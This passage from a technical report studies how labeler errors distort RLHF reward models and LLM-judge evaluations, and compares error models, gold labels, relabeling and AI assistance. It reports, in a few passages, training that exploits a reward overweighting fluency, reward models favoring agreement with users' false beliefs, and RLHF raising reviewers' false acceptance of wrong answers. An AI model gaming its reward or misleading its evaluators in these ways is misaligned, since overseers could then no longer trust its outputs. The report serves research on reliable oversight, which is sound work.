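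Li and colleagues also ran three methods that don't filter out noise. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME did badly on HalfCheetah but came first more often than chance on Walker and Quadruped. The results show that a filter for random noise can be worse than no filter, but not that it usually is.

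Patterned errors can also be less harmful than random ones, so an error rate alone is a poor guide to how much harm the errors will do. Reversing labels only on pairs of similar clips often did little damage, since similar clips tend to have similar rewards. In another test, a small vision-language model compared images of a pole balancing on a cart and got 46% of the comparisons wrong, mostly on images that looked alike. A system that learned from its labels scored −201, while one that learned from labels with the same amount of random noise scored −2,237 (closer to zero is better).

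### How optimization magnifies the remaining error

A reward model may be accurate on typical responses and still be a bad target for training, because training favors the responses that score highest. Some of those score highly because the reward model overrates them.

Random errors slow this process without reversing it. Suppose true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors have half the standard deviation of quality. If we pick the top-scoring of 10 responses, the reward model overrates it by 0.34 standard deviations of quality on average. With 1,000 responses, that figure rises to 0.72, but the chosen response's true quality also rises, from 1.4 to 2.9 standard deviations above average.

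Training can amplify a systematic error in the reward. In the fluency example, the learned reward was 0.6 times correctness plus 0.4 times fluency, although labelers cared only about correctness. Suppose the same effort improves fluency three times as much as correctness. That effort then adds 3 · 0.4 = 1.2 to the reward if it goes into fluency and 0.6 if it goes into correctness, so training improves fluency until it can't be improved further. If a partial correction shifts the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, training still favors fluency, which adds 0.9 compared with 0.7 for correctness. At 0.8 and 0.2, training favors correctness, which adds 0.8 compared with 0.6 for fluency. A modest difference in the remaining error can therefore determine what the language model learns.

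If fluency and correctness conflict, training can make the answers worse. Suppose each gain of 0.1 in fluency lowers correctness by 0.05. If the learned reward gives correctness a weight of 0.6 and fluency a weight of 0.4, this trade raises the reward by 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01, so training keeps giving up correctness for fluency.

Similarly, in experiments by Freedman and colleagues, the median loss in performance was zero for every type of mistake about the available options, because the robot's wrong beliefs usually did not change its choice of route. But in a few cases the loss was large. Skalse and Abate show that the worst-case loss from following the wrong reward is proportional to their measure of distance. Hong and colleagues add that some environments amplify small disagreements between rewards, so they see no way to bound the loss in performance without knowing where the learned reward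 will be used.

Optimization can also make a correct error model wrong, as in the QuALITY experiment. If RLHF raised the reviewers' false acceptance rate from 40% to 65% while accuracy stayed at 50%, a developer who corrected for errors using the old rates would estimate that accuracy had risen to 75%.

### Checks that can reveal a wrong model

The most direct check is to compare the error model's predictions with gold labels that were not used to fit it. A small number of labels can be enough. A developer who assumes that reviewers slip 10% of the time expects them to accept two or three out of 25 wrong answers. The reviewers in the running example would accept about ten. If the assumption were right, a count that high would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

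The comparison should also be made within groups of answers. Suppose 40% of the wrong answers sound confident, and reviewers accept all of those and none of the others. A model that gives every wrong answer a 40% chance of acceptance would still pass the overall test. Splitting the wrong answers by tone exposes the problem, but someone first has to suspect that tone matters. After each round of RLHF, the new gold sample should include some of the highest-scoring answers.

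Without gold labels, a developer can test an error model by checking how often two reviewers disagree about the same answer. For example, if half of 200 answers are correct, reviewers who independently misjudge 10% of all answers should disagree on about 36. Reviewers who independently accept 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones should disagree on about 66. Reviewers who accept the same confident wrong answers and independently misjudge only 10% of the correct ones should disagree on about 18. These counts are easy to tell apart, but a match does not prove that the model is right, since shared mistakes cause no disagreement.

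Freedman and colleagues point out that if a person chooses something the robot's model rules out as impossible, the model's assumptions must be wrong, and the robot should fall back on some safe default behavior.

When the data can't settle the error rates, a developer can vary them and see which conclusions hold throughout. Suppose we know that reviewers accept between 85% and 95% of correct answers and between 30% and 50% of wrong ones. If they accept 65% of all answers, the share that is correct is between 33% and 64%. The raw figure is therefore too high, but we can't tell whether most of the answers are correct. The range depends on the assumptions behind it. If we instead assumed that reviewers misjudge correct and wrong answers at the same rate, between 0% and 25%, the range would be 65% to 80%, which doesn't contain the true value.

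A range can still be enough to make a decision. In the fluency example, ratings alone could not determine λ, the weight that labelers' judgments of correctness give to actual correctness. The first answer had a correctness of 0.8 and a fluency of 0.1, and the second had 0.5 and 0.9. Working out the labelers' values for each possible λ shows that the first answer is better whenever λ is below about 0.82. A developer who is sure that λ is below that threshold can rank the two answers without knowing its exact value.

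The same idea can limit what training exploits. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.8, the value of correctness is positive throughout the range, but the value of fluency could be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.25. A cautious developer would reward only changes that count as improvements for every λ in the range. This rule rewards more correctness but not more fluency alone, so the language model can't raise its reward just by sounding better. But it also gets no reward for clearer writing that readers would have valued.

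## Modeling the errors or improving the labelers

Rewarding only what looks good under every plausible error model is safe, but it discards some of the information in the labels. The developer could instead spend money on better labelers, on gold labels that narrow down the error model, or on more labels of the same kind. We can compare these options by how many error-free labels each purchase is worth.

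### What a label is worth

Suppose half of all answers are correct and labelers misjudge correct and wrong answers at the same known rate ρ. Correcting the observed share of answers labeled correct involves dividing by 1 − 2ρ, which multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/(1 − 2ρ)². Each label therefore carries (1 − 2ρ)² times as much information about the true share of correct answers as an error-free label.

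| Error rate ρ | Value in error-free labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.04 |

Training labelers so that their error rate falls from 30% to 20% makes each label worth 2.25 times as much, so it saves money if the cost per label, including the training, rises by a smaller factor. For example, 10,000 labels at $1 each with a 30% error rate are worth 1,600 error-free labels. After the training, about 4,450 labels would be worth the same, so the developer saves money if the training costs less than about $5,500. The same 10-point reduction quadruples the value of labels that start at a 40% error rate, but adds only 56% to the value of labels that start at 10%.

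If the error rates differ between correct and wrong answers, each label is worth a fraction R² of a gold label, where R² is the squared correlation between observed and true labels. The reviewers in the running example accept 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, which gives an R² of 0.27. A thousand of their verdicts are thus worth about 275 gold labels, provided the two acceptance rates are already known.

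### What the error model costs

Usually nobody knows the reviewers' error rates, and measuring them requires gold labels. Suppose a developer has unlimited verdicts from the reviewers and buys gold labels for 200 random answers, which show that 100 of the answers are correct. The table shows how precisely the developer can then estimate the share of correct answers in the whole batch. The first two standard errors are from the section on error matrices.

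| Use of the 200 gold labels | Standard error | Equivalent number of gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the reviewers' acceptance rates, then correct their verdicts | 5.7 points | 76 |
| Count the correct answers and ignore the reviewers | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Best combination | 3.0 points | 276 |

The gold sample provides two separate pieces of information: how often reviewers accept each kind of answer, and how many answers of each kind there are. The correction uses only the acceptance rates, and it magnifies any error in them because it divides by the gap between them, which is 0.50. Counting uses only the number of answers of each kind. The errors of the two estimates are independent in large samples, so their values in gold labels add up, and combining them is worth 276 gold labels. The prediction-powered estimator with an adjustable weight achieves this.

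Unlimited verdicts add little because they only show that reviewers accept exactly 65% of the batch. The developer still needs gold labels to learn that 69% of the accepted answers and 14% of the rejected ones are correct. The verdicts remove only the variance that comes from chance differences in how many accepted answers end up in the gold sample, which is 27% of the total.

If the reviewers judge 1,000 other answers instead of an unlimited number, the best combination is worth 259 gold labels. They must also judge the 200 gold-labeled answers, so 1,200 verdicts replace 59 gold labels. Collecting the verdicts is worthwhile only if a gold label costs more than about 20 times as much as a verdict.

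Reducing bias takes fewer gold labels than getting a precise estimate. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, if a judge is right with probability q on both kinds of answer, the corrected estimate has less bias than the raw one once the calibration set exceeds roughly 2q/(2q − 1)² labels. That is about 3 labels for a judge with 90% accuracy and 30 for one with 60%. But bias is the average error over many repetitions, so a single estimate corrected with so few labels could still be far off.

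### A limit of a factor of two

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general limit on how many gold labels cheap verdicts can save. They consider a developer who estimates how often a model's outputs are good, using gold labels for a random sample and any number of cheap yes-or-no verdicts. If the estimate is unbiased, the verdicts can make the gold labels worth at most 1/(1 − R²) times their number. For the reviewers this factor is 1.38, which is how 200 gold labels become worth 276.

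Their main theorem shows that R² is at most one half when a judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it is judging. The judge's verdicts can then at most double the value of the gold labels.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are also 90% accurate. Out of 100 answers, the judge is most useful if it rejects all 10 wrong ones, in which case its 10 errors are correct answers that it also rejects. Half of the answers it rejects are then correct, and gold labels are needed to establish that proportion. R² is 0.44, and the saving is a factor of 1.8.

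The theorem has several conditions, and a project may be able to escape the limit if it breaks one of them:

- **The judge is better than the model.** If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. This can happen when checking an answer is easier than producing one, or when a strong model judges a weak one.
- **The project doesn't sample uniformly.** It can group items by type and sample within each group. In the paper's experiments with the best models, though, cheap verdicts rarely saved more than a factor of two compared with using the same groups and no verdicts.
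- **The verdicts are scores instead of yes or no.** This helps somewhat, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit of two for prediction-powered inference with scores.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the best possible saving from yes-or-no verdicts was often well below a factor of two, and exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot responses, the saving never reached two. The theorem also applies to crowdworkers.

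A judge's verdicts can agree with gold labels at a high rate without reducing the number of gold labels needed. For example, if a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts a random 95% of its answers will match the truth 90.5% of the time.

Estimating a judge's error rates and correcting its verdicts is more precise than counting gold labels only if R² exceeds about one half. That is the same threshold as in the theorem, and it explains why Choi and colleagues rarely found that a judge saved human labels. They found 6 successes in the 56 pairings mentioned earlier and none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. The best pairing was GPT-5.5 judging the far weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where checking the answers directly would have taken 1.45 times as many human labels as calibrating the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were 84% accurate, yet calibrating it would have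 taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

Running the judge also costs money. For the six successful pairings, using the judge was cheaper only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

A model's stated confidence can sometimes make estimates of its accuracy more precise without more human labels. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by stated confidence and checked a random sample from each group, in proportion to the group's size. With 200 human labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. The stated confidence did not have to be accurate for this to work.

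In practice, corrected labels tend to beat a small gold sample on its own, as the theory predicts. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference on four datasets of short texts. On average, both methods came closer to the reference results than a small number of expert labels alone did. Design-based supervised learning did better overall, but its results varied more between datasets.

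### When an error model pays for itself

So far, the gold labels have come from the batch that the developer wants to measure, but the developer may be able to estimate the error rates once and reuse them. Suppose the developer uses 2,000 gold labels, half of them for correct answers, to estimate the reviewers' acceptance rates. Each later batch then needs only 1,000 ordinary verdicts to get the same standard error as 200 new gold labels, 3.5 points. If a gold label costs as much as 20 verdicts, the error model is cheaper overall from the 14th batch on.

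This works only while the error rates stay the same, and earlier sections gave several examples of rates that changed with the model that wrote the answers. Any error in the estimated rates also affects every batch in the same way, so averaging across batches doesn't remove it.

Modeling has more to offer when the goal is to train a reward model. The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved applies to an average and to methods that ignore the content of the items. An error model that describes how confident wording sways reviewers can correct millions of comparisons that will never get gold labels. Modeling is therefore useful mainly when a developer can learn the pattern of errors once and use it to correct many items without gold labels.

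Xu and colleagues' correction for elaborate wording is an example. At most levels of recall (the share of the best answers found), a cheap judge with the correction cost less than a frontier judge. Only the frontier judge found all of the best answers, at a cost of about $0.42. Choosing comparisons more cleverly without correcting the bias raised recall only from 0.50 to 0.51, so money spent on well-chosen labels is largely wasted if the labels share an uncorrected bias.

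### More labels for each item

The simplest way to improve labels without changing the labelers is to collect several per answer. With independent errors at a 30% rate, the majority of three labels is wrong 21.6% of the time and is worth 0.32 error-free labels. Three labels on three different answers are worth 0.48 in total, so if more answers are free, it is better to label each one once. Relabeling is better once another answer costs about as much as one label, as it might if each answer is a long record of an AI agent's work.

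Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis studied this trade-off in *Get Another Label?* (2008). They found that relabeling improves the trained model in some cases but not in others, and that relabeling selected uncertain items generally works better than relabeling everything.

Real errors are not independent, which makes relabeling less effective. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had crowdworkers check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five ratings was right 80.6% of the time. If the errors had been independent and the sentences equally difficult, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time.

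### Changing what labelers know

If labelers make mistakes because they lack a fact, telling them the fact may be the easiest remedy. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar and colleagues tested this remedy on labelers' beliefs about what an AI system can do. For example, a labeler who overestimates a self-driving car's abilities may prefer a short route along a cliff, which could be good for a perfect driver but terrible for one that sometimes slips. Training on that preference could send the car over the cliff.

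They recruited 259 people and kept 138 after attention checks and balancing the groups. One group first watched a simulated car overtake safely, another watched it drift out of its lane and crash, and a third saw no such video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). But the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

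So a short video can shift preferences, but this doesn't show that more accurate beliefs produce better training data, and a simulation gives mixed evidence. When the agent never moved at random, labelers who knew this produced an average score of 7.9, while labelers who thought it moved at random 30% of the time produced 1.7. When the agent moved at random half the time, the correct belief produced −7.4 and the belief that it never did produced −8.5. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, the belief that it never did produced 3.1, compared with 1.5 for the correct belief.

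Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labelers representative, unfiltered examples of the current system's behavior before they judge it. This takes little effort, since the developer only has to run the system. But a misleading selection would shift the labels as easily as a representative one.

### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also teach people to judge the way the learning algorithm assumes they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried this with clips of a delivery vehicle moving around a grid. One common algorithm assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Another assumes that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one in which the vehicle's decisions are closer to the best possible ones. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination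 does well by the first standard and badly by the second.

The researchers taught everyone how many points each event was worth, so they knew the true reward. They then tried three interventions:

- **Displaying the relevant number.** When people saw each clip's total reward or regret, their choices moved significantly toward the corresponding model. Real projects can't do this, because they don't know the reward.
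- **Training.** People who learned to calculate one of the two numbers also moved significantly toward that model. After switching to a new game, only those trained on total reward still did, perhaps because calculating regret had tired the others out.
- **Rewording the question.** Asking which path has "better immediate outcomes" moved people slightly but significantly toward total reward. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect.

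A closer fit to the assumed model did not always produce a better learned reward. In the original game, training people to use total reward made the learned reward worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identifiability problem, since labelers can follow the assumed model perfectly and still leave the reward ambiguous. The training and wording experiments had only 9 or 10 people per group, so they are better evidence that these interventions can work than of how large the effects are. They also don't show that training corrects misconceptions, because everyone had learned the rules of the game beforehand.

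### Checking and paying labelers

Careful work takes effort, so developers may want to pay annotators more for it. Liu, Wang and colleagues, whose model of inattention appeared in the first section, study how to do this when preferences have no answer key. They propose measuring how consistent each annotator is. Comparing annotators with an expert works poorly because a careful annotator may have different tastes from the expert.

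To see how consistency reveals attention, suppose a labeler gives an item the same label whenever they pay attention and flips a coin otherwise. A labeler who pays attention 80% of the time will agree with their own earlier answers on 82% of repeated items, while one who pays attention 60% of the time will agree on 68%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare two kinds of contract. A bonus for passing a threshold is simple, but a payment that rises steadily with measured quality makes better use of the checks. With n checks per annotator, the company's loss from not seeing quality directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the rising payment, but only about as fast as 1/√(n log n) under the bonus. Quadrupling the checks cuts the loss to a quarter under the rising payment and to slightly less than half under the bonus.

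Such checks encourage attention but not accuracy, because a reviewer who accepts every confident wrong answer is perfectly consistent and would earn the full payment. Paying for agreement with other labelers would be worse when most of them share a mistake, because it would penalize the few who label correctly.

### Help from AI

An AI assistant can give labelers information they lack, but it can also make them repeat its mistakes. Jain and colleagues separated these effects using an AI fact-checker that searches the web. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, more often than the crowdworkers, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the crowd majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the crowd for these sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

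The researchers then gave different groups of crowdworkers different parts of the fact-checker's output. Only search results with selected quotations, shown without the AI's verdict, significantly improved accuracy on the 280 hard sentences, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. People given this help did better than unassisted people when the AI's hidden verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the verdict was right, but significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Giving the hard sentences to crowdworkers with quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

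Quotations no longer helped in a later round with the same pool of crowdworkers, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence did harm. The workers were more practiced by then, and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Under the simple assumptions of the first table, that makes each rating worth about 1.7 times as much. So a project has to keep testing whether its assistance still helps.

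*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found smaller benefits in experiments where GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people answered questions about knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best rule for dividing questions between them reached 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

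People saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was unsure. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong. For training data, human labels matter most on the questions the model gets wrong, because a developer could use the model's own answers for the rest.

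They also split questions into smaller tasks and gave people the ones the model was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on the reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY but did not raise it on deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model created tasks about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. All the participants were laypeople, and experts might have gained more.

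Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also report discouraging results in *Confirmation bias*. None of the simple forms of assistance they tested helped overall when evaluators knew that a model was usually but not always right. In one study, though, seeing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. They also reanalyzed earlier experiments with more positive results and concluded that those results had probably depended on evaluators knowing things the models did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

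Giving labelers the same assistance can also turn individual errors into shared ones. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove anything, but the risk matters because methods such as Dawid-Skene treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, and labelers who read the same critique may agree only because of it.

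In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that better labeling improves a reward model. They started with a model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks, then added data that people had checked in one of three ways.

| What the human checkers had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | 1.1 |
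| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 3.2 |

The smallest gain could be chance, because reward models trained on the three sets of data already differed by up to 0.6 points before the checking. The largest gain is more convincing, but the checkers could consult strong language models, so part of it may come from the models' knowledge rather than from better human judgment.

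### Improving AI labelers

When the labeler is a language model, instructions can reduce its bias without further training. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) compared a standard prompt with one that names and describes the bias to avoid. The second prompt raised Gemma 4 26B's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8% on tests of authority bias. Asking the judge to critique its first verdict for a particular bias and then decide again worked best in most cases. This method raised the same model's accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6% on tests of bias toward long responses.

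Both methods require the developer to know which bias to name, and that knowledge is already a simple error model. They add only a longer prompt or a few extra calls, so they are worth trying before any statistical correction. They are still needed even with better training data. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one of the Skywork reward models were still highly susceptible to several of them.

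### Leaving the labels as they are

A developer can also train on uncorrected labels and hope that the model's existing knowledge makes up for the mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model with roughly GPT-2's ability. With an extra loss term that reinforced its own confident predictions, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks, much better than the labels it learned from.

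Random errors are the easiest to overcome in this way, because nothing in an item predicts whether the labeler will get it wrong. But a strong model can learn a systematic mistake like any other pattern, and Burns and colleagues warned that future models might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a weaker model's errors.

A few wrong labels can outweigh strong prior knowledge. Suppose a learner recognizes every wrong answer and starts with 1,000-to-1 odds that labelers want correct answers and make mistakes 20% of the time. The rival theory is that they accept 80% of answers that sound confident, correct or not. Under the rival theory, a labeler is four times as likely to accept a confident wrong answer, so five such labels make the odds about even. Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but it also moves a model toward whatever predicts the labels.

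Real reward models show the same weakness. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the reward models that often favored agreement with users' false beliefs were built on pretrained language models. Adding more uncorrected data doesn't solve the problem either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on 12 million additional preference pairs without checking them, and it was no better than the one they started with. Filtering the pairs improved the model steadily, and reversing the labels that their checks had rejected improved it further.

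### Which option fits which conditions

The best option depends on whether labelers make the same errors, whether those errors are stable over time, whether judgments still vary with the truth, and whether gold labels are available. Some rows of the table are based on mathematical results, and others on one or two experiments.

| Conditions | Favored option | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are random slips | Train on the labels as they are and label more items | Slips average out, and a constant error rate leaves the ranking of answers unchanged |
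| Errors differ between labelers, and at least three judge each item | Model each labeler's errors from their disagreements | Dawid-Skene can recover the error rates without gold labels if errors are independent |
| Errors are shared and stable, judgments vary with the truth, and gold labels are available | Fit an error model once and reuse it on many items | The break-even calculation above, and the wording correction by Xu and colleagues |
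| Errors are shared, and the project needs one average | Buy gold labels for a random sample and use cheap judgments as a supplement | The factor-of-two limit from Dorner and colleagues |
| Errors are shared and change over time | Improve the labelers, and draw a new gold sample after each round of training | Labelers' error rates rose after RLHF in the QuALITY experiment, and assistance stopped helping practiced raters in the study by Jain and colleagues |
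| Judgments do not vary with the truth | Give labelers the missing information or find different labelers | The correction would divide by zero, and a belief model is incomplete if labelers never notice a problem |
| Errors are shared, and no gold labels are available | Give labelers evidence and tools, or ask them to predict each other's answers if a few probably know better | The gain of 3.2 points found by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, and the surprisingly popular rule's success on state capitals |
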